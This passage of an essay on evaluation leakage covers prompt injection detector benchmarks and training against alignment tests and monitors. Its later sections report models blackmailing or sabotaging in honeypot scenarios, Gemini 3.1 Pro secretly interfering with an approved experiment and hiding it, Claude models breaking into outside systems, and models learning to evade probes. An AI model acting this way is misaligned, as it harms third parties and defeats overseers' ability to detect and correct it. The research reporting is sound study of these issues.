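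However, they had removed only images that closely resembled a particular test image. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, a sketch of a cat could stay in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this remaining overlap domain contamination. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. In a training set from the 2023 study that had been filtered against six test sets, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were renditions. Before filtering, the share was at least 7.9%.

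They then trained CLIP on 57 million images the classifier had labeled natural. This version did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that training on renditions explains a significant part of CLIP's original performance. The 2023 result still holds for near copies, but that experiment had left most of the shared style in the training data.

The two experiments also test different abilities. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) distinguishes handling a completely new style from handling a new combination of a familiar style and a familiar object. A model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs needs only the second ability to recognise a sketch of a dog. Models trained on the 2023 data could rely on that ability, whereas the 2024 experiment tested the first. To support a claim about new styles, a tester therefore has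 to keep whole styles out of training, just as a claim about new people requires splitting the data by person.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Collections of attacks on language models are especially prone to this problem because many contain only attacks and are used alongside separate collections of harmless text. A detector can then label prompts correctly by recognising which collection they came from, without having learned what an attack is.

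Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the main results, leaving six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless ones and six with both. The detector was a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

Fomin first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so each dataset appears in both the training and test data. The AUC was 0.996, but it fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means the chance that a harmless prompt scores higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

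Six of the datasets came with official test splits. A vendor who tested on these would have been using properly held-out data, but for most of them the accuracy was much higher than when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training:

| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test split | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
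| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences for SafeGuard and Deepset may not mean much. Datasets with a single label can't explain the whole problem, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin left out each of the five datasets with a reasonable mix of harmless and malicious prompts.

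The gap also appeared with other language models. It was 8.0 points of AUC for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, although cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 for all of them. Individual failures were hard to predict. When Fomin trained the detector without InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, it caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks using Llama's activations and none using Qwen-3.5-2B's.

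Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. A dataset with only one label has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the separately trained detectors. If one detector generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. This difference in scores still matters to a company that must use one threshold for all its mail, and it resembles the way thresholds fail on new data.

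#### Whether the detector uses marks of the source

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. A detector could therefore use traces of the source dataset, but these results don't show that it does.

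To look for signs of reliance, Fomin checked how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was left out. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full detector and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, then

retention of feature j = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

One feature was much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 kept less than half their weight, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The number depends on the cut-off, ranging from 7 features at 30% to 28 at 70%.

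Switching off the 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

#### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the detector less dependent on individual datasets. The table shows how each changed accuracy in leave-one-dataset-out testing:

| Remedy | Change (points) |
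|---|---|
| Switching off shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |
| Training against a classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmless and malicious prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving all datasets equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

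The AUC gap and these accuracy changes are on different scales, but none of the changes is large. Fomin didn't search all possible settings, so a better-tuned remedy might do more.

The last row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions from the activations changed accuracy by only about 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in e-mails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The fall on InjecAgent is understandable, because an instruction hidden in a tool's output is both typical of that dataset and a real sign of an attack.

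Leave-one-dataset-out testing can itself be too optimistic if the remaining datasets were made in a similar way to the one left out. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of requests for harmful content. The detector caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. The method can also be too pessimistic if the omitted dataset is unlike anything the detector will encounter in use.

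### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own inputs

A buyer can't leave a dataset out of a finished product's training, but can test the product on inputs from a different source. Liu (2026) did this with fifteen released prompt injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a calendar or a product database. The detector screens each tool's output for hidden instructions before the agent reads it.

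Liu needed both harmless and injected tool outputs with reliable labels. Two benchmarks for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and Liu used these as follows:

1. Run the correct tool calls without any attack or language model, and record the outputs. These are harmless by construction.
2. Insert an attack wherever an outsider could have written the text, and run the same calls again.
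3. Compare each output with its clean version. Label it as injected if it has changed and as harmless if it hasn't.

Searching the outputs for the attack's text would have been less reliable, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

The procedure also makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the source, since the harmless and injected outputs come from the same tools in the same format. For comparison, Liu tested the detectors on BIPIA, an established benchmark that inserts attacks into e-mails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table gives detection at 1% FPR for six of the fifteen:

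| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Buyers could realistically make this mistake. Liu cites a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison that used BIPIA's e-mail and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects such attacks effectively.

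Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, although fifteen detectors are too few to measure it precisely. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) also found, in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, that the best detector changed with the test. Transformer networks were strongest on data like their training data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simpler detector based on word patterns stayed competitive on a set of difficult cases.

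False-positive rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 at the detectors' default thresholds. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, including a message that contained only a notice of a password update. If the agent stopped whenever PIGuard flagged an output, it would fail 59.8% of its tasks with no attacker present.

#### What the training data explains

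PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each clean document. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 71 of the 125 attacks in the training half but none of those in the test half.

The 95.1% in the table is for the test half only. When Liu included the training half, detection rose only to 97.9%, so copied attacks made little difference. PIGuard had learned from attacks by the same makers, inserted into the same kinds of document. (Some of the documents were copies too. The training data included 31% of BIPIA's clean e-mails, and Liu's restriction to the test half applied only to the attacks.)

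PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu could therefore test whether training on an attack's wording helps when the surrounding input is new. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. These rates show no sign of a benefit, but nine attacks is a small sample. If Liu used all the attacks equally often, those nine account for about 85 outputs, and the margin of error on the difference is at least 11 percentage points.

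Liu found no benchmark attacks in the training data of Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Its developers published the script that assembles the data, and Liu searched the five sources that contain attacks in documents or tool outputs. None contained an attack from BIPIA or InjecAgent, or a marker of AgentDojo's attack templates. Like other searches for exact copies, this one could have missed paraphrases.

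Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence for PIGuard is strong, but only two detectors could be audited, and format can't explain all the results. Sheltron trained on agent inputs but caught only 20.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2%, although its documentation doesn't mention such training. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks give the model explicit orders, much like the prompts Prismor trained on. The wording of the attacks may therefore matter as well as the format around them.

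Liu also gave general-purpose language models the user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something else. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, caught 55.3% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 78.3% on τ-bench. Its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so its results show that a system can recognise many of these attacks without having trained on the benchmark.

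Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, so all these detection rates are upper bounds on what a company could expect against a determined attacker. Liu also set each detector's threshold on the same harmless outputs used to test it, which favours the detectors. The false-positive rates at default thresholds don't depend on the attacker, but they could differ on real tool outputs, which are messier than simulated ones.

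### Testing for marks of the source

The company can apply Liu's method to its e-mail by inserting the attackers' instructions into copies of some of the harmless messages. Each original and its altered copy then have the same sender, layout and topic. If the tool separates the original 200 malicious messages from the 2,000 unrelated harmless ones well but does poorly on these pairs, it was probably relying on differences between the sources.

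The company can also check how easy the original test was. It could train a simple classifier on some of the messages, using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and test it on the rest. If this classifier has an AUC of 0.95, the vendor's tool could have done nearly as well without using the meaning of the messages. An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring only about the features the company included.

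Finally, the company should report results for each source separately, as it should for groups of people. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, accuracy averaged about 81% across all datasets but ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on one harmless dataset.

### When the same-source score is the right one

One could reply that the 95.1% figure correctly measures how well PIGuard detects new attacks of the kind in BIPIA, and that the mistake is to treat it as a measure of something broader. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about dependent samples supports this reply.

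Testing on inputs made in the same way as the training data is appropriate when future inputs will come from the same process and nobody has a reason to change that process. A factory that photographs the same part with the same camera needs to know how well its system works on those photographs. Someone who uses CLIP to sort sketches benefits from the millions of renditions in its training data, whether or not CLIP could have sorted sketches without them. A company that runs an AI agent should likewise prefer a detector trained on tool outputs like those its agent receives.

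A same-source score is also useful as a minimum requirement. Systems usually do worse on unfamiliar sources, so one that fails on familiar sources is probably not worth testing further.

Attackers, however, have a reason to change the process. Suppose a tool catches 95% of attacks from familiar sources and 40% of attacks from unfamiliar ones. The expected detection rate is 84% if four-fifths of future attacks come from familiar sources, but 51% if only one-fifth do. Even if the company estimates that share correctly today, it will fall as attackers send more of whatever gets through. The company should therefore ask for both detection rates and give more weight to the rate for unfamiliar sources.

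The reply also doesn't justify the 0.996 in Fomin's study. Much of that test consisted of identifying whether a prompt came from a collection of attacks or a collection of harmless text. In a real inbox, harmless and malicious messages arrive through the same channel, often in the same format, so hardly any user needs a system that sorts prompts by collection.

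## Choosing, tuning or repairing the system with the held-out data

A developer can keep the held-out examples out of training and still leak information about them by making decisions based on the system's held-out score. Choosing the best of several versions this way leaks a little information, while training the system on the held-out examples it got wrong leaks much more.

### Choosing the best of several versions

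In the earlier example, a vendor chose the best of 20 equally good tools, and luck raised the winner's score. To calculate by how much, suppose each tool would get 90% of inputs right in the long run and the vendor tests all 20 on the same 500 held-out inputs.

Each score has a standard error of about √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, above the true accuracy of 90%. The version with the highest score will therefore average about 92.5% on the held-out data, but a buyer who tests it on new inputs will measure about 90%.

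For k equally good versions with true accuracy p, tested on n inputs,

expected overstatement ≈ e_k × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where e_k is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. With p = 90%, the overstatement in percentage points is approximately:

| Versions compared | e_k | 500 inputs | 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
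| 20 | 1.87 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Comparing 100 versions instead of 20 adds less than a point, while using ten times as many inputs removes about two-thirds of the overstatement.

In practice, versions of one system tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so their scores are correlated and choosing the highest one overstates performance less. If the correlation is 0.75, the overstatement falls by half, to about 1.25 points.

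Picking the winner also helps if the versions really differ in accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies average 90% with a standard deviation of 1.34 points, and chance varies the scores by the same amount. On average, the winner will then score about 93.5% and have a true accuracy of about 91.8%, so about half of its lead over 90% is real. The vendor was right to choose this version but shouldn't advertise its accuracy as 93.5%.

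Choosing a version by its held-out score can make the measured robustness gap too small or too large. Suppose each of the 20 versions has a true clean accuracy of 90% and a true robust accuracy of 60%, and always gets an altered input wrong if it got the original wrong. If the vendor picks the version with the highest measured robust accuracy, it will measure about 64% on altered inputs and 91% on clean ones, a gap of 27 points rather than the true 30. If the vendor picks by clean accuracy instead, the measured gap will be about 31 points.

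A separate test set avoids these errors. A company comparing several vendors' tools could use half of its messages to choose a tool and the other half to measure how well that tool works. If the result is disappointing and the company switches to the runner-up, both halves have influenced the choice, so the company needs new messages to measure the runner-up.

### Selection effects in 2,047 datasets

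Roth used real data to measure the effects of selection and other kinds of leakage. The study covered 2,047 two-class tabular datasets with 100 to 946,799 rows each (median 1,901). Most experiments used logistic regression and random forests. Roth ran each analysis twice with the same five-fold cross-validation, once correctly and once with a deliberate leak, and recorded the difference in AUC.

Roth sorts the leaks into four classes:

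| Class | What goes wrong | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | The developer fits scaling or similar preprocessing to all rows, including test rows | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Selection | Test scores guide the choice of configuration, seed or stopping point | +0.008 to +0.045 |
| Memorisation | The training data contain copies of test rows, or the developer duplicates rows before splitting | +0.001 to +0.073 |
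| Boundary | The developer splits at random, but the system will be used on later data or new groups | About +0.01 for groups, +0.023 for time |

To study the choice of configuration, Roth prepared 19 combinations of algorithm and settings. The leaky procedure chose the combination with the best test score out of ten, and the correct procedure chose one at random. The leaky procedure's score was 0.040 higher on average and was higher in 92% of the datasets.

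A second experiment varied the seed, a number that fixes the random choices an algorithm makes during training. Two random forests that differ only in their seeds should therefore be about equally good in the long run. Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average raised AUC by 0.045, again with an increase in 92% of the datasets.

Roth then repeated both experiments on samples of different sizes:

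| Rows | Best configuration | Best seed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

At 100,000 rows, choosing the configuration still added 0.035, while choosing the seed added only 0.003. Roth's explanation is that the effect of luck shrinks as the dataset grows, but the advantage of a better configuration remains. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the configuration effect at the median dataset size and 8% at 100,000 rows, so most of the effect in large datasets is a real improvement and not leakage.

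The overall pattern is plausible, but there are three reasons to doubt the exact figures. The first is that the seed effect drops suddenly between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, from 0.059 to 0.007. If luck shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as Roth assumes, the effect should have fallen only to about 0.037. The datasets also changed at that point, from 239 with at least 2,000 rows to 152 with at least 10,000, which may explain part of the drop.

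A separate experiment on 1,965 datasets found a much smaller seed effect. Taking the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. These figures are hard to reconcile with the larger estimate of 0.045. If 0.016 is the better measure of luck, luck explains about 40% of the configuration effect at the median size instead of 90%.

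With only one configuration, both procedures pick at random and should score the same, but in this comparison the leaky one scored 0.021 lower on average and came out ahead in only 20% of the datasets. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise wouldn't put the same procedure behind in so many datasets, so the two must differ in some other way. Going from one configuration to ten raised the score by 0.061 from that starting point, so 0.040 may underestimate what choosing adds.

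Roth also cautions that the main experiments didn't cover images, text or neural networks, and that deliberate leaks may differ in size from accidental ones. Roth develops software meant to prevent such leaks, although the experiments didn't use it.

Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets, using six common metrics, and on 31% of the datasets the winner depended on the metric. A vendor who calculates several metrics and reports the most flattering one has therefore also made a selection. Roth also found that the usual 95% interval around a cross-validated score contained the score on separate held-out data only about 55% of the time. The five training runs in a cross-validation share most of their data, so their results vary less than independent ones would. This makes the interval too narrow, and a lead that is mostly luck can look decisive.

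### Deciding when to stop training

Many systems train by going through the data repeatedly. The developer checks the score on held-out data after each pass and keeps the best version, a method called early stopping. This is a normal use of a validation set. If the developer uses the test set instead, every pass adds another version to choose from. In Roth's experiments, choosing a version by its test score raised AUC by 0.008 on average and increased it in 76% of the datasets. The effect may be small because versions from successive passes are nearly identical.

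The stopping point matters more in adversarial training, where errors under attack can rise on new images late in training while they keep falling on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this on several image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They also reported that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all recent refinements to adversarial training.

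This makes published comparisons of robustness hard to interpret. If one developer reports the version with the best robust accuracy on the test set and another reports the version from the end of training, the first may look better only because of when training stopped. To avoid this, both should attack a separate set of validation images at every check, use those results to choose the stopping point, and then attack the test images only once.

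### Using one held-out set many times

Reusing the held-out data distorts the score more when each result influences the next decision. Suppose a developer tries a hundred small changes and keeps each one that raises the held-out score. Some of the kept changes help only on those examples, and these chance gains add up. The simple formula for choosing among a fixed number of versions doesn't cover this case, because later versions depend on earlier results.

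Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to reduce the problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. The developer never sees the held-out data and can only send questions about it to a program, such as "how accurate is version 7?". The program works as follows:

1. Calculate the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, return the answer from the training data.
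3. If they differ by more, return the held-out answer with a little random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold, which also includes some noise, is about four points. Version 7 scores 91% on the training data and 90% on the held-out data, so the program returns 91%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. Version 12 scores 99% and 90%, so the program returns 90.6%. The developer can see from this that the version has overfitted, and the budget falls from 50 to 49.

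The method relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect the answers, so the developer can't learn much about individual held-out examples. The budget limits only the questions on which the two sets disagree, so the developer can ask many more questions in total.

The company could try this by dividing its own messages into two halves and using one in place of the training data. But with only 100 malicious messages in each half, the two detection rates would typically differ by about six percentage points by chance. The threshold would have to be larger than that, so the program would hide most of the differences the company cares about. Roth recommends using the final held-out set only once, a stricter rule that suits small samples better.

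#### Whether reuse explains the drop on ImageNet

Public benchmarks are reused more than any private dataset because many research groups compare their systems on the same test examples for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing classifiers on a new set of images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

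Roth cites this drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues instead attributed it to the new images being slightly harder. They found that classifiers with higher accuracy on the old images also had higher accuracy on the new ones, and that the improvements were larger on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the peculiarities of the old images, the improvements should have been smaller on the new ones.

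A lower score on a fresh set therefore doesn't prove that anyone overused the old one. The company can check whether the new messages are harder by testing a second tool on both sets, provided nobody chose or tuned that tool with the old messages. If its score falls by the same amount, the drop is probably just due to harder messages.

### Repairing failures and running the test again

Suppose the company sends the vendor the 42 malicious messages that the screening tool missed. The vendor adds them to the training data and delivers a new version. When the company runs the same 200 messages again, the detection rate rises from 79% to 98%.

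This score shows that the vendor fixed most of the known failures without breaking much that worked. Software engineers run regression tests after every change to check the same things. But the score doesn't estimate how many new attacks the tool will catch, because all the improvement is on messages that are now in its training data.

If the tool's answers vary between runs, some of the improvement may not come from the repair. In an extreme case, the tool has a 79% chance of catching any malicious message, whatever the message contains. On a second run, an unchanged tool would catch about 33 of the 42 messages it had missed. It would also miss about 33 of the 158 it had caught, but the company would see this only if it reran all 200.

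The company can learn more by sending the vendor only half of the failures, chosen at random, with related messages kept together. It also needs new attacks from other sources, such as attacks that another company received after the first version's release. It should run both versions of the tool on the new attacks, because the old version may not score 79% on them. The results might look like this:

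| Messages | Number | Caught before repair | Caught after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures sent to the vendor | 21 | 0 | 20 |
| Failures kept back | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Attacks the tool already caught | 158 | 158 | 155 |
| New attacks from other sources | 200 | 154 | 162 |

On the original 200 messages, the detection rate rises from 79% to 90.5%. But the new version catches 20 of the 21 failures the vendor trained on and only 6 of the 21 it didn't train on, so the repair mostly taught the tool to catch those particular messages.

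The rate on the new attacks rises only from 77% to 81%. Suppose the new version catches 14 attacks that the old one misses, and misses 6 that the old one catches. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the company doesn't have good evidence that the repair helps against new attacks.

The failures the company kept back can't replace the new attacks, because they may share templates or authors with those it sent. A repair can also worsen detection of other kinds of attack, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues added known attacks to a detector.

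The company should also test the tool on new harmless messages. A vendor can raise the detection rate by making the tool stricter, but a stricter tool also flags more harmless messages, and that increase appears only in the false-positive rate.

Each new set counts as fresh for only one round. Once the company sends the vendor failures from the set, or rejects a version because of it, the set has influenced the system, and the company should record this in the usage log. A company that expects several rounds of repair therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks, or must divide its supply in advance and use one part per round.

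### Rejecting a system and training against the test

Using a test to reject bad systems can be much safer than training systems to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using measures of good behaviour to train language models, summarises Matt MacDermott's argument for this. His argument is about tests for alignment, meaning whether an AI system's behaviour and goals are what its developers intend.

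Suppose that only 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce an aligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. So if the developer trains models by different methods, discards the ones that fail and keeps the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer will have to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

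Now suppose the developer instead trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a misaligned model that fails needs only a slight change to pass. Training will probably make that change, because it is a much smaller step than becoming aligned. Nearly every model then passes, aligned or not, so a pass is almost no evidence of alignment, and the probability that the model is aligned stays near 10%.

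In general, for models from a given training process,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

Discarding failures leaves the last fraction at 0.9/0.1, or 9. Training against the test pushes it towards 1.

#### Objections based on the starting odds

The 50% figure depends on favourable assumptions. If only 1% of the models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Discarding models that fail is still better than training against the test, but neither method gives the developer a model they can rely on.

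The calculation also treats the methods as independent, but they all come from one research community and may mostly work or mostly fail together. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 19% of methods succeed, or hard, so that only 1% do. The average success rate is still 10%, and a first model that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the ten failures suggest that the problem is hard, and the eleventh has only about a 25% chance of being aligned.

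Training against the test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. The penalty might steer some models towards real alignment early in training, before they are capable enough to get around the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a model would have a 60% chance of being aligned even if every misaligned model passed, compared with 50% from discarding failures. MacDermott's conclusion therefore depends on the empirical question of whether the penalty makes models more aligned or only better at passing.

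#### The blurred line between training and validation

Developers usually look at which models scored well, try something similar and aim for the highest score they can get, rather than choosing methods at random until one passes. This is closer to training against the test than MacDermott's example suggests, although each decision uses much less information than a training algorithm would.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that whether a developer has used a measure in training is a matter of degree. It depends on how often the evaluation measure fails in the same cases as the training measures. Suppose a developer trains a model to satisfy a judge that reads its answers, then evaluates it with a second judge built in the same way. The second judge wasn't used in training, but it will miss much of the same misbehaviour as the first. A test based on the model's internal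 activations might miss different cases, which would make it more informative.

The essay uses the example of a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of misbehaviour in a model's activations. If developers train a model against one fixed probe, a new probe fitted afterwards will probably still work. If they refit the probe every hundred steps and keep training against it, the model's activations may become hard for any probe to read. These are the essay's predictions, not experimental results. It recommends that developers with several different measures use some for training and save the rest for evaluation.

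### Testing successive snapshots of a model

Developers of large language models often save snapshots during training and run the same evaluations on each one. The results can influence which snapshot gets released, even if they never influence training. Suppose 20 snapshots each misbehave in 5% of situations, and the developer tests each on 100 scenarios and releases one that misbehaves at most once. Each snapshot has about a 4% chance of meeting that standard. If the snapshots err independently, there is a 53% chance that at least one meets it. Successive snapshots are usually similar, so the real chance would be lower.

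A critic of Anthropic's 2025 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 objected that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots and used the results to guide further training. In the critic's view, any model released this way would be bound to pass, so a pass could not show whether the model was aligned, had learned to behave well only in the tested cases, or recognised tests and behaved differently in them. The critic wanted some evaluations kept back and run only on the final version, but acknowledged that if that version failed and the developers then fixed it, those evaluations would also have begun to guide training.

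One author replied that the assessment relied mostly on searching for inputs that made the model behave badly, not on a fixed list of tests. Anthropic had also not trained the model on scenarios like the one in which it resorted to blackmail, because the team thought this fix was too narrow. The author accepted that repeating the search until it found nothing would raise many of the same problems, and said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe.

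A second author said that Anthropic had not kept any evaluation back until the end, but had given less weight to those that had strongly influenced training. This author also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point, since the team had also tested early snapshots and previous models. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about deception, but not to the worry about narrow learning. If an early snapshot misbehaves and a later one doesn't, the developers may have fixed the underlying problem or only the cases they tested.

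### Training close to an evaluation

Anthropic later trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on how far such training carries over to other situations.

Their evaluation puts a model in three kinds of fictional situation where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They call these scenarios honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers generated new scenarios with a similar structure and trained copies of the model on responses that turned the option down. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice:

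| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the honeypots but differed on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures of this kind. They warn that training on data close to an evaluation is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

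The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

The advice data was unlike the evaluation, but its effectiveness depended on the final step of producing it, in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely. Without that step, the trained model chose the unethical option 19% of the time, little better than with no additional training.

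Kutasov and colleagues also used the honeypot scores to compare many versions of their training data, and so chose the advice dataset partly on those scores. The dataset's result of about 1% may therefore be slightly too good, and the broader assessment is better evidence for the dataset. They do consider training close to a test sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, because fixing the tested behaviour is then the whole aim.

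### Writing new tests after the old ones pass

A model that passes the old scenarios may still fail in new ones. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They found that models from several companies failed in other ways, such as helping a user hide fraud.

Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a scenario where an AI agent at a research laboratory objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

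These figures don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When testers keep the inputs on which a particular system fails, they make its score too low, just as a developer who keeps the best-scoring system makes its score too high. Lynch and colleagues warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make it fail. To compare the models fairly, a tester would need new scenarios that nobody had adjusted to any of them.

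Real incidents can also reveal gaps in the tests. Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It said that its audits before release had not warned of the severe misalignment it found afterwards, and that it has since added tests for this behaviour. If developers use these tests to guide training, they will again need different ones to check whether the behaviour has changed beyond the tested cases.
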